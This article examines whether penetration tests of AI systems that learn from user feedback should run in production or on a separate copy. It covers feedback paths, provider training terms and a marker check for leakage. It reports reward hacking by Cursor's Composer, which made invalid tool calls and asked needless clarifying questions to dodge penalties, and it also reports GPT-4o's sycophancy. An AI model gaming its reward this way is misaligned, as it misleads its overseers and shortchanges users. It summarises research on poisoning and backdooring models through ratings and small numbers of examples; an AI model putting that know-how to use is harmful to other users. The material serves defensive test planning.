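# Penetration testing AI models that learn from feedback: production or a separate test environment?

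## What a penetration test does to a model that learns

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within agreed limits, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The testers use an attacker's tools and methods, record what worked, and give the owner a list of things to fix. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a medical check-up, which finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. The comparison holds only if the test leaves the system unchanged. If the system contains an AI model that learns from what users type and how they rate its answers, the model can also learn from the testers' hostile inputs. Other people may then get different answers, during the test or long after it.

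Whoever commissions such a test therefore has to decide whether to run it in production or on a test copy. Production is the live system that users depend on. A test copy, which engineers often call staging, is a separate instance that the owner builds for testing.

### Why testers attack live websites

Deciding where to test an ordinary web application is not very hard. LevelBlue's *Penetration Testing of A.I. Models* notes that testing in production is common. Most test attacks leave little behind. In an SQL injection, the tester types database code into a form field, such as a search box, to see whether the database runs it. If the code only reads data, nothing remains once the page has loaded. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, the tester saves a small script in a comment, for example, and it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. The script stays until someone deletes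 the comment.

LevelBlue, a security company, classifies SQL injection as ephemeral and stored cross-site scripting as easily reversed. However, an injected SQL fragment that deletes a table does lasting harm unless someone has a backup. Competent testers know beforehand what each fragment does, so they avoid destructive ones on a live system. But nobody can tell from reading a hostile prompt what it will do to a model that trains on it three weeks later.

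The usual safeguards also suit websites better than learning models. Under the UK government's guidance for digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a team should bring in outside testers before its service enters public beta or uses real user data, so some testing happens before any real users can be harmed. The agreement with the testers should also commit them to stop at once if they disrupt the service. Disruption to a website tends to show quickly and to end roughly when the attack does. But a chatbot may run normally throughout the test, with any damage appearing at the next update, after the test is over.

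### How a model goes on learning after release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) set during training. In the simplest arrangement, the developer freezes the weights at release, and the model keeps nothing from the prompts it answers. A tester can spend a week getting it to say awful things, and the weights will be the same for the next user. The tester's prompts affect later replies only within the same conversation, which the software gives the model again before each reply.

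A model that learns after release goes round a loop instead:

1. The operator collects interactions: prompts, answers, and signs of what users thought of the answers. A user may give the sign on purpose, with a thumbs-up, or the operator may infer it from behaviour, for instance from someone deleting a suggestion.
2. The operator turns these records into a training signal, usually a score for each answer or a statement that one answer was better than another.
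3. A training run adjusts the weights so that answers with good scores become more likely.
4. The operator checks the new version, with automatic tests and sometimes with a trial on a small share of users.
5. The new version replaces the old one for everybody, and the collecting goes on.

Preference training is the middle of this loop, where people's judgements of answers become a signal and the signal steers the weights. Developers often do it with a second model, a reward model, which gives every answer *A* a score *r(A)*. The scores have a definite meaning. The probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

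P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. Training first fits the scores to the choices that people actually made, and then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. A tester's click enters the calculation on the same terms as anyone else's, unless the operator has taken it out.

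The rating can therefore matter more than the hostile prompt. Suppose a tester asks an insurer's support bot for another customer's claim history. The bot refuses, and the tester gives the refusal a thumbs-down, out of habit or to see what the button does. The system now records a correct refusal as a bad answer. If the system learns only from ratings, the same prompt without the thumbs-down would not have affected training.

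This loop went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a follow-up, OpenAI explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The update reached the public even though OpenAI routinely runs safety checks and then a small A/B test, in which a few users get the new version and the company compares ratings and usage.

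The episode shows that user ratings in a major product can change the answers everyone gets, and that checks before release can miss those changes. It isn't evidence that a few testers could have a similar effect, because the feedback came from ChatGPT's ordinary users, in numbers no test team could match.

### A wide definition of learning

Many systems change with use without going through all five steps. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* defines continual learning twice. The glossary gives the narrower definition, methods of adjusting or further training a deployed model using operational interactions and feedback. Later, for security purposes, the NCSC widens it to "any time that your model's behaviour is affected by data collected during operation".

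Under the wider definition, a chatbot with frozen weights still learns if it keeps notes between conversations, looks up past support tickets before it answers, or sits behind a filter that engineers retune each month on recent traffic. This definition is better for deciding where to test, because the owner needs to know whether test traffic can change what other people get, regardless of whether the change is in the weights or in a database. The location does matter for cleaning up, since deleting a database row is far easier than removing something from the weights. The NCSC adds that continual learning is "not always obvious", so an owner may wrongly believe that a model is frozen.

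The NCSC treats "online learning" as a synonym. The term is more useful when kept for systems that update soon after receiving data, because speed matters so much here and some products learn within hours. The NCSC's definition applies to a chatbot that learns from ratings, but its detailed advice may not, because its principles do not specifically deal with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that many developers use for preference training.

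The NCSC advises owners to treat a retrained model as a new model, because retraining can make it lose correct behaviour and can change its answers most at the edges of what it does well. The findings of a penetration test on a learning system therefore go out of date quickly, whether the test runs in production or in a separate environment. By the time the owner reads them, users may be talking to a different version from the one the testers attacked.

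Continual learning can still be a sound choice. The NCSC says it keeps models accurate as conditions change and presents attackers with a moving target. But it also lets possibly untrusted people influence how the model behaves, and a penetration tester's job is to act like the least trustworthy of them.

### The argument for testing somewhere else

In a LevelBlue post dated June 2024, Mike Klepper concludes that if a model takes in active feedback, or goes on learning in some other way, it "may be best" to test it outside production. He warns that attacks that testers submit could influence the model's behaviour long after the test, because the model would have trained on them. Some of these are poisoning attacks, which feed a system data to make it learn something the attacker wants, and a successful poisoning attack could affect other people using the system at the same time. Recovery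 would also cost money, because retraining takes computing power and storage.

These reasons overlap. Long-term influence, harm to other users and persistence mostly describe the same event, test data getting into training. For that to cause harm, the operator has to collect the testers' sessions, fail to filter them out, train on enough of them to shift the model, and then miss the shift when checking the new version. If any of these steps doesn't happen, none of the harms that depend on training occur. Klepper's worry about concurrent users also requires the system to learn from the sessions before the test ends, or to share some kind of memory between users. With a monthly update, the test would instead affect people who use the system the next month.

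Cost can be an argument for testing in production or for using a separate test environment. Klepper partly concedes this by counting the price of a test environment alongside the price of retraining. A faithful copy of a large model can be expensive to run. Whether it costs less than the accident it prevents depends on how likely the accident is, which Klepper does not discuss.

This short post from a security vendor gives reasons but no measurements. Klepper does not estimate how many hostile prompts would alter a model or cite a test that altered one. Poisoning experiments supply some of the missing numbers. MSSP Alert published the same text as *Understanding Penetration Testing of A.I. Models* under a sponsorship programme and identified Klepper as a practice director at AT&T Cybersecurity Consulting, so this is an experienced practitioner's judgement in a marketing channel. The reasoning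 is sound, but it shows only that a live test of a learning model could do lasting harm, not how often one would.

Still, Klepper raised a question that a client could easily have missed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a piece by the assessment firm Schellman from about five weeks earlier, lists six questions for planning such a test. Some are about whether the client uses an outside provider's model, hosts its own, or has fine-tuned or trained one. The rest are about the client's goals, its wider security strategy and the testers' methods. None of the six covers whether the model learns from use or where the test should run, so a client could answer them all fully and still have the testers training the live model.

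### Tay

People worried about users teaching chatbots bad habits well before ChatGPT, largely because of Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to get better at conversation by talking to people, and some users set out to teach it abuse. Within about sixteen hours it had posted racist insults, praise of Hitler and denials of the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

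Accounts differ on how much of Tay's racist language was learned. The usual explanation is that users poisoned its training data. According to the case record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users exploited this feedback loop to skew the data towards racist language. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear at the time how much Tay had "learned", since users had goaded it into many of the remarks and in some cases had ordered it to repeat slurs. The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, also traced many of the worst of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets to the command "repeat after me", though some of the stranger ones were unprompted.

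For anyone planning a test, it matters whether a bot repeats a slur on command or has learned it. Repeating on command is a bad feature, but it need not affect what the bot says to the next person, whereas a bot that has learned the slur may use it with someone who never asked for it. Finding out which happened with Tay would have required asking it the same questions before and after the abuse, from an account that took no part. The screenshots that made Tay famous can't settle this, and the public doesn't know whether "repeat after me" was a built-in command or something Tay had picked up. Tay is therefore weak evidence that hostile users can retrain a live model in a day, but somewhat better evidence that an owner may be unable to show afterwards whether they did.

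Tay's second appearance gets less attention than its first but bears more directly on test environments. On 30 March, a week after the launch, the account began posting again. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, describes it talking to itself and several other accounts in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter as part of testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). The company did not say how. A system that engineers were testing could still post to the public account, which a separate test environment is meant to prevent.

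### The options

An owner can run the test on the live model. The testers then attack the same target real attackers would, and the owner relies on safeguards to keep the test traffic out of the data the model learns from.

The owner can instead build a test copy of the model and confine the attack to it. The testers can then really try to poison the model without harming users, as long as the copy is really separate from production. The more closely the copy matches the production system, the more useful the findings are.

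The owner can also split the testing between production and a separate copy. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, a later post by Sarath Nair, recommends a similar split for many organisations. They would start with a structured test of the system's components, often before it goes into production, and move on to red teaming once the controls are mature enough to withstand it. Red teaming is adversarial testing that, for AI, looks for harmful or unwanted outputs as well as security holes. Nair uses the term for simulating a realistic attacker from end to end, and considers it suitable for high-risk systems already in production. He splits the work by purpose and by the system's maturity. If the model learns, the owner can also split it by whether an attack can reach anything the model learns from. Klepper observes that much of an AI system's exposure lies in its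 cloud, network and ordinary application software, which existing methods already cover. Testers could attack those parts live, as they would on any website, and use the copy for hostile conversations and ratings.

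## Finding out what the system learns from, and how fast

To keep hostile conversations out of the data the model learns from, the owner first has to list the system's feedback paths. A feedback path is a route by which a user's input, rating or behaviour affects later answers. Different teams may look after different paths, so the person who commissions the test may know of only one.

For each path, the owner should write down who gets the changed answers, how to reverse the change, and the update cycle, which is the time from collecting feedback to serving a system changed by it. The cycles in the table are rough guesses at typical times, and the owner should replace them with figures from the engineers because products differ so much. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights.

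| Feedback path | Who gets changed answers | Update cycle | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the weights directly on user signals, such as accepted suggestions | Everyone who uses the model | Hours to weeks | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and remove the test data before the next run |
| Periodic fine-tuning on logged conversations | Everyone, or one customer if that customer has its own version | Weeks to months | Delete the conversations before the run; after it, go back a version or retrain |
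| Retraining the reward model on ratings | Everyone, once the chatbot has trained against the new scores | Weeks to months | Restore the old reward model and the chatbot version that went with it |
| Retraining a safety classifier on logs | Everyone whose messages pass through it | Days to months | Restore the old classifier |
| Memory for one user | That user | Seconds to a day | Delete the entry |
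| Memory that a team or customer shares | Everyone in the shared space | Seconds to a day | Delete the entry and any summaries made from it |
| A search index that users can write to | Anyone whose question brings up the new text | Minutes to a day | Delete the text and rebuild the index |
| Cached answers | Anyone who asks a similar question | Immediate | Clear the cache |
| Automatic selection among prompts or models by rating | Everyone, or one group of users | Minutes to days | Reset the counts and fix the choice by hand |

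Memories, indexes, caches and automatic selection don't change the chatbot's weights, and they tend to take effect fastest. A support bot that looks up past tickets copies the best passages into its prompt, so a tester's ticket can become source material for the next customer's answer. A cache saves money by storing the answer to one question and reusing it for similar enough questions. If a tester gets a bad answer into the cache, another user may receive it within seconds.

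Automatic selection is easier to overlook. Suppose an operator runs two sets of standing instructions for its chatbot, one stricter than the other, and software gradually sends more traffic to whichever gets better ratings. Testers who give a thumbs-down to every correct refusal lower the stricter set's ratings. Enough of these ratings could cause the software to move all users to the laxer set without any training.

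NCSC points out that learning on a local system, such as one person's device, changes only that instance, but that some designs then use the local instances to update a central model. In those designs, a change that began on a tester's laptop can reach the central model and may affect other users.

Tracing data in both directions helps to find paths that nobody remembers. The owner can take each thing a user can do (type, upload, rate, accept, edit, report, give up) and follow the record of it until it stops. The owner can also start with the version now in production and check which data went into each of its parts. This is quick if the engineers have followed the NCSC's advice to track data through the whole process, so that they can trace an error or an attack to its source, but otherwise somebody will have to read the code.

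### Two products that learn within hours

Cursor, an AI code editor, is a good example because its engineers have described two of its feedback loops in some detail. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning), reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

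Cursor turns every accepted or rejected suggestion into a number. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%. Training on this reward teaches the model to stay silent unless the programmer has at least a one-in-four chance of accepting. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

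Testers can leave a chatbot's rating buttons alone, but they can't use Tab without giving feedback, because ignoring a suggestion and typing on also counts as feedback.

Tab's training method also needs fast updates. The method, called a policy gradient, can use only actions taken by the version being trained, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, each round of releasing a checkpoint and collecting data took one and a half to two hours. Jain calls this approach unusual and says that most other providers release a new model only every few months. A live test lasting one working day would span about four of Cursor's rounds, and testers in the afternoon could be attacking a model that had trained on their morning's work.

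Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it is trained on user feedback. Software in the editor records how users respond, a data pipeline turns the responses into rewards, and a training run adjusts the weights. Each cycle takes in billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The engineers then test the new checkpoint and deploy it if they find no significant regression. The process takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions of Composer in a day.

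Jackson and colleagues do not list all the signals, but they report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor evidently records both, so a tester who swears at Composer or deletes its work at the end of a session may be sending feedback.

CursorBench is one of the test suites that a checkpoint must pass. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the suite's tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers, and it measures code quality, efficiency and the agent's behaviour with users as well as whether the code works. Such a suite should catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming, but it could easily miss a narrow bad habit learned from testers unless one of the tasks happened to trigger it.

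Composer has picked up habits that nobody intended. It issues a tool call to read a file or run a command, and at first the pipeline discarded every example with an invalid call. Because failing at a task could result in a negative reward and an invalid call resulted in no reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers stopped this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

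Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The engineers noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

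Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want the job done and respond badly when it isn't. That is probably right, but it also means that users encounter the fault before the engineers do.

The inventory should include records that the pipeline discards or leaves unscored. A penetration test produces many strange records, such as malformed calls, sessions that stop halfway and scripts that never reply. The owner should find out what score each of these gets, since the people who designed the reward probably did not have testers in mind.

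These descriptions go out of date fast. Most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions, and the live loop was an addition. In May 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2.5, which learned from 25 times as much synthetic data as Composer 2, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Anyone planning a test now would have to ask Cursor whether the five-hour loop still runs, and on which model.

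What the system learns from also depends on the account's settings. Cursor promises in its Slack app directory entry that with Privacy Mode on, neither it nor any third party keeps the data or trains on it. Martisiute (2026) warns in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that with the mode off, the company may train its models on prompts, editor actions and code, which she had accidentally allowed on her own account.

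### Models rented from a provider

Many companies build their chatbot on another company's model, which they reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Test traffic can then feed two separate training loops. The chatbot company may keep logs and fine-tune on them, and the model provider may train on the requests it receives, but the provider's terms cover only the provider's own training.

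OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar defaults for business customers but differ in the exceptions. The main documents are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?* (one for commercial products and one for consumer plans), Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its accompanying answers.

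| Provider | Does it train on API traffic? | Does it train on consumer chats? | What happens when a user rates an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, unless the organisation opts in | It may, unless the user opts out | In consumer products, it may train on the entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | No, by default | Yes, if the user allows it; it may also train safety models on conversations flagged for review | It stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, for business customers too |
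| Google | Not on paid use; it does on unpaid use, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | In the Gemini app with "Keep Activity" off, feedback hands over the last 24 hours of chats as well |

A single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can therefore undo an opt-out. This exception is easy to miss. Another OpenAI page with the same title, updated in March 2026, gives the same defaults but leaves out the exception for ratings, so someone who read only that page would think opting out was enough. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in the organisation, which is safer than asking testers to remember not to use them.

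A customer may be unable to get its testers' rated conversations back. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's and customer's identity before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects privacy, but it probably also prevents anyone from identifying the testers' conversations.

Business customers can also opt in to having their data used for training. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes settings that let an organisation's owner share traffic from all projects or only selected ones. In return, some organisations get up to 1 million free tokens a day on the larger models and 10 million on the smaller ones. This offer is tempting for a test project, which sends many prompts and earns no money, so someone should check the setting on the day the test begins.

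Google counts API traffic as paid only if it goes through a cloud project with an active billing account. A company may run its product on a paid project while an outside tester creates a new key on a project without billing. Outside the exempt countries, Google can then use the tester's prompts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. The same terms forbid any attempt to bypass the safety features, and much of a chatbot penetration test consists of such attempts. The chatbot's owner should get Google's written permission before the test.

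Providers may also use hostile prompts to update their safety systems. Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on consumer conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has not agreed to general training. Google says it uses Gemini app data to update safety classifiers and filters, and it still uses chats to protect its services when "Keep Activity" is off. Testers' conversations are among the most likely to be flagged. Using them may improve a filter, but it could also make the filter block innocent questions with similar wording, and either way the defence that the testers measured has changed.

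Private chat modes close some of these paths. According to OpenAI's guide to consumer data, the company does not train on Temporary Chats or use them for memories, but a temporary chat that the user saves becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's settings. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve its Claude models. Testers could ask Anthropic whether that promise also covers its safeguards models.

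All these terms set out what a provider may do. They give no update cycle, and a provider with permission to train on a conversation may not do so. API models have tended to stay the same between releases. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported OpenAI's assurance that its API models have version numbers, have finished training and do not update in real time with requests. For a test, a model name that includes a date is a better choice than one that ends in "latest", because the provider can switch "latest" to a new version partway through.

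### Questions for the vendor

The vendor may be the provider or a firm that has built a product on the provider's model. "Do you train on our data?" is a poor question, because a vendor can truthfully answer no while a shared cache or a filter goes on changing. These should get more useful answers:

1. Which parts of the system can change because of what our users type, upload, rate or do? Please include memory, search, caches, filters and the software that chooses a model or prompt.
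2. For each part, who else gets the changed answers?
3. What are the shortest and longest times between collecting our data and serving a system that it has changed?
4. What is the training setting on the exact accounts and projects that the testers will use, and who can alter it?
5. What happens to a conversation after a rating, a bug report or a safety flag, and does that override the setting?
6. Can you exclude named accounts from every path before the test, and find and delete their data after it? At what point does deletion become impossible?
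7. What tests must a new version pass, and can we see which version answered each request?
8. Which other companies receive the traffic, and what would they answer to these questions?
9. Do your terms allow this test, and will you confirm that in writing?

A sales team will usually have to pass these questions to an engineer. If the engineer can't answer the one about exclusion, the owner should assume that the testers' data will go wherever everyone else's does.

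### The marker check

An owner can also look for feedback paths from the outside by planting a marker, a harmless invented fact or phrase whose later appearance shows that the system has learned from the test. For example, a tester uses one test account to tell an insurer's support bot that the cat at the insurer's first branch was called Brindlewick Osk. After one update cycle, a colleague on an unrelated account asks the bot for the cat's name. If it answers "Brindlewick Osk", information has travelled from one user to another.

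The fact should be one that no customer would ask about or act on, because it may spread. It should be too odd to guess and absent from the web, which the bot may be able to search. It shouldn't look like a person's name, a phone number or an address, since operators often strip personal details from training data. The colleague should ask the question once before the fact is planted, as a baseline, and must never include the answer in the question. Chatbots tend to agree with users, so one asked "Was the cat called Brindlewick Osk?" may well say yes.

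A tester can distinguish the paths by putting one name in a conversation, another in an uploaded document and a third in an answer that gets a thumbs-up. If a name comes back within a minute, it probably came through a cache, a shared memory or a search index. If it first appears just after a new checkpoint goes live, training is the more likely explanation. Also asking from the account that planted the names will show whether the bot remembers things for that one user.

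Asking once is not enough, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it produces the marker with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At *q* = 10%, thirty attempts would all miss it about 4% of the time. So thirty misses are fairly good evidence that the bot gives the marker less than 10% of the time for that wording of the question, but they can't rule out a rate of 1%.

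A negative result is stronger evidence about the fast paths than about training. If a shared memory or search index had stored the marker, a direct question would probably have retrieved it, so repeated negative results make that kind of leak unlikely. They are weaker evidence about training because the operator may have filtered out the marker or skipped an update after the new checkpoint failed its tests, or the second account may have been using an older version. Before drawing conclusions about training, the owner should confirm that a new version went live and that the second account was using it. If the provider releases a model only every few months, the wait may be longer than the whole engagement.

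A single mention may also be too little to affect the model, even if test data does reach training and a larger amount would.

Planting a fact, such as a cat's name, can also fail to reveal learning in systems that learn from ratings. If a tester supplies the name, gets the bot to repeat it and gives that answer a thumbs-up, the training signal rewards repeating what the user has just said. It may not teach the bot to recall the name in a new conversation. Composer's broken tool calls were a learned habit, not a learned fact, so a question about a cat would not have revealed them. To detect a learned habit with a marker, testers would have to reward a harmless one, such as ending every answer with a particular word, and check whether it appears in other users' answers. On a live system, this would deliberately train a product that real users are using, so the test belongs on a separate copy.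 In production, the owner has to rely on the engineers' records of which data went into each update.

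## Estimating how far a test could change the live model

A list of feedback paths shows where test data could go, but not how much it would change the model. A week of testing might add a few thousand prompts and a few hundred ratings to the logs. Several research groups have measured how similar amounts of data can affect a model. Nearly all of them were trying to change the model as much as they could, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an ordinary penetration test.

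### What a user can teach with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a tester's position. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers, but can't touch the training data or write the model's answers. The attacker therefore writes prompts that make the model sometimes give a true statement and sometimes a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. The output has to vary because if the model never gave the false statement, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would hardly change the weights.

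When prompted this way, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and the two small models in the study gave it 47% and 68% of the time. At these rates, an attacker would need roughly two prompts for each useful thumbs-up.

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model that is small by current standards (7 billion weights), on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection of ratings that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a chatbot with rating buttons might.

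The first false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The model picked this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the poisoning and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

Poisoning also worked with false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time with no poisoned data, because small models tend to accept plausible claims about markets, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones.

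These results come from multiple-choice questions, but customers don't usually give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked an open question about an invented animal or a news event, the model mostly answered as it would have before the attack. This held for training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. Multiple-choice questions can evidently detect a change in the model's preferences that is too weak to show in conversation.

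Insecure code was the exception. The attackers rewarded programs that skip checking a website's security certificate, and the model then wrote such programs in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, the risk from a penetration test may be closer to the code result than to the wag result, because a model already knows how to comply with a harmful request or read out a customer record. It has learned to prefer refusing, and a tester's ratings might weaken that preference.

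Different training settings may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of question. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-fifth as large as for the multiple-choice tests, and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing.

The effect was also smaller under DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The figures were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The paper calls this "comparable" to KTO, which is hard to accept when KTO's figures were 51% and 65%. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the rise from the original model. An owner whose system trains on pairs has less reason to worry about this attack than the headline figures suggest.

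Hillel and colleagues trained open models on simulated feedback. They did not attack a commercial product, whose operator may filter ratings in ways they could not test. They showed that ratings from ordinary accounts can change what a model prefers, and sometimes what it does, but not how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT or an insurer's support bot.

### Does the testers' share matter, or their number?

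In some kinds of training, a test's effect on the model doesn't seem to depend on the testers' share of the data. People who favour testing in production often assume that it does when they say that a handful of testers among millions of users can't make a difference.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones read proportionally more text. The researchers added documents to this text that taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few for any model, but 250 were enough for all of them, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents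 made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is closer to how a model learns from users' conversations. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service to plant a backdoor that would make it answer in German when it saw a trigger phrase. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once somewhere between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned.

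They also fitted a curve to these results. With *k* poisoned examples in a set of *n*, the success rate is roughly

(2/*n*)^(*c*^*k*), where *c* is about 0.9.

The rounded value of *c* is too coarse to give exact counts, but the curve shows that the size of the training set matters little. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth, whatever the exact value of *c*. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training set, the attacker would need a hundred times as many. The researchers warn that other curves would fit the same points, so this one may not hold far outside the range they tested.

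The false-news result in *LLM Hypnosis* supports the same conclusion, since 10,000 clean examples failed to cancel the effect of 100 poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction, while the clean examples push in many directions unrelated to the false claim.

This explanation also suggests that dilution should work when ordinary users give feedback on the same kinds of answers as the testers. Nobody else mentions wags, and no clean example in the backdoor experiments contained the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicted the attacker. But ordinary users do rate answers about billing and react to refusals. If testers give misleading ratings to such answers, thousands of honest ratings counteract them.

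The extreme case is a system that only keeps an average. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use one as a simple example of learning from untrusted feedback. Leaving out their safeguards, each new value *z* changes the running estimate like this:

new estimate = (1 − *η*) × old estimate + *η* × *z*

where *η* is a small step size. Suppose honest users' values average *μ*, and a share *ε* of the values comes from an attacker who always sends *a*. The estimate then settles around (1 − *ε*)*μ* + *εa*, so the attacker has moved it by *ε*(*a* − *μ*). The number of false values doesn't appear in the result at all. If honest traffic doubles and the attacker sends no more than before, the damage roughly halves.

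Bose and colleagues focus mainly on attackers who watch the model change and adjust what they send. Earlier work had found such attacks more powerful than poisoning a dataset once. Penetration testers also adapt to what they see, and on a product that updates as often as Cursor's, they could adjust their attacks from one version to the next.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned preference data for 22 models and found that the effect rose steadily with the logarithm of the poisoned share. The effect could still depend on the number of poisoned examples, because in a training set of fixed size a larger share is also a larger number. Souly and colleagues point out that this study, like others before theirs, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data in a way that would separate the two explanations.

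In one test, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data to make models mention a chosen company or political subject after a trigger phrase. Averaged over four such targets, the poisoning raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by about 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. A number of poisoned examples that is harmless to one model may therefore be enough to change another, so an owner can't rely on a safe number from a paper.

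The figures of 250 documents and 50 examples shouldn't be taken as the point at which a penetration test becomes dangerous. The attackers in those experiments wrote the training examples themselves, including the answers, and made every one teach the same behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting round safety rules. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is usually getting data into the training set, which testers on a live system with an open feedback path can already do.

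### Working out the numbers for a particular system

An owner can do a rough estimate before the test by calculating both the number and the share for each path. Suppose testers send 5,000 prompts to a service the size of Cursor's Tab, with 400 million requests a day and a new version about every two hours. In two hours the service handles about 33 million requests, so even if all 5,000 prompts fall between two updates they are only

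5,000 / 33,300,000 = 0.015%

of the data. If the service learns something like an average from them, nobody will notice. As a number, though, 5,000 is far above the counts that planted backdoors. The owner should then ask how many of the prompts teach the same thing. If the testers try a hundred unrelated attacks fifty times each, there are only fifty examples of any one lesson, and the system may not score all of those. If a script sends 5,000 variants of one attack and accepts every success, dilution is much less reassuring.

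Suppose a company's own support bot gets 2,000 ratings a month, and 200 of this month's come from testers. That is a tenth of the data, the same number and share as in the wag experiment. The bot has far fewer users than Cursor, so each test rating counts for much more. If both products learn from ratings, the small internal one is probably easier to change, even though it may feel like a safer place for a live test.

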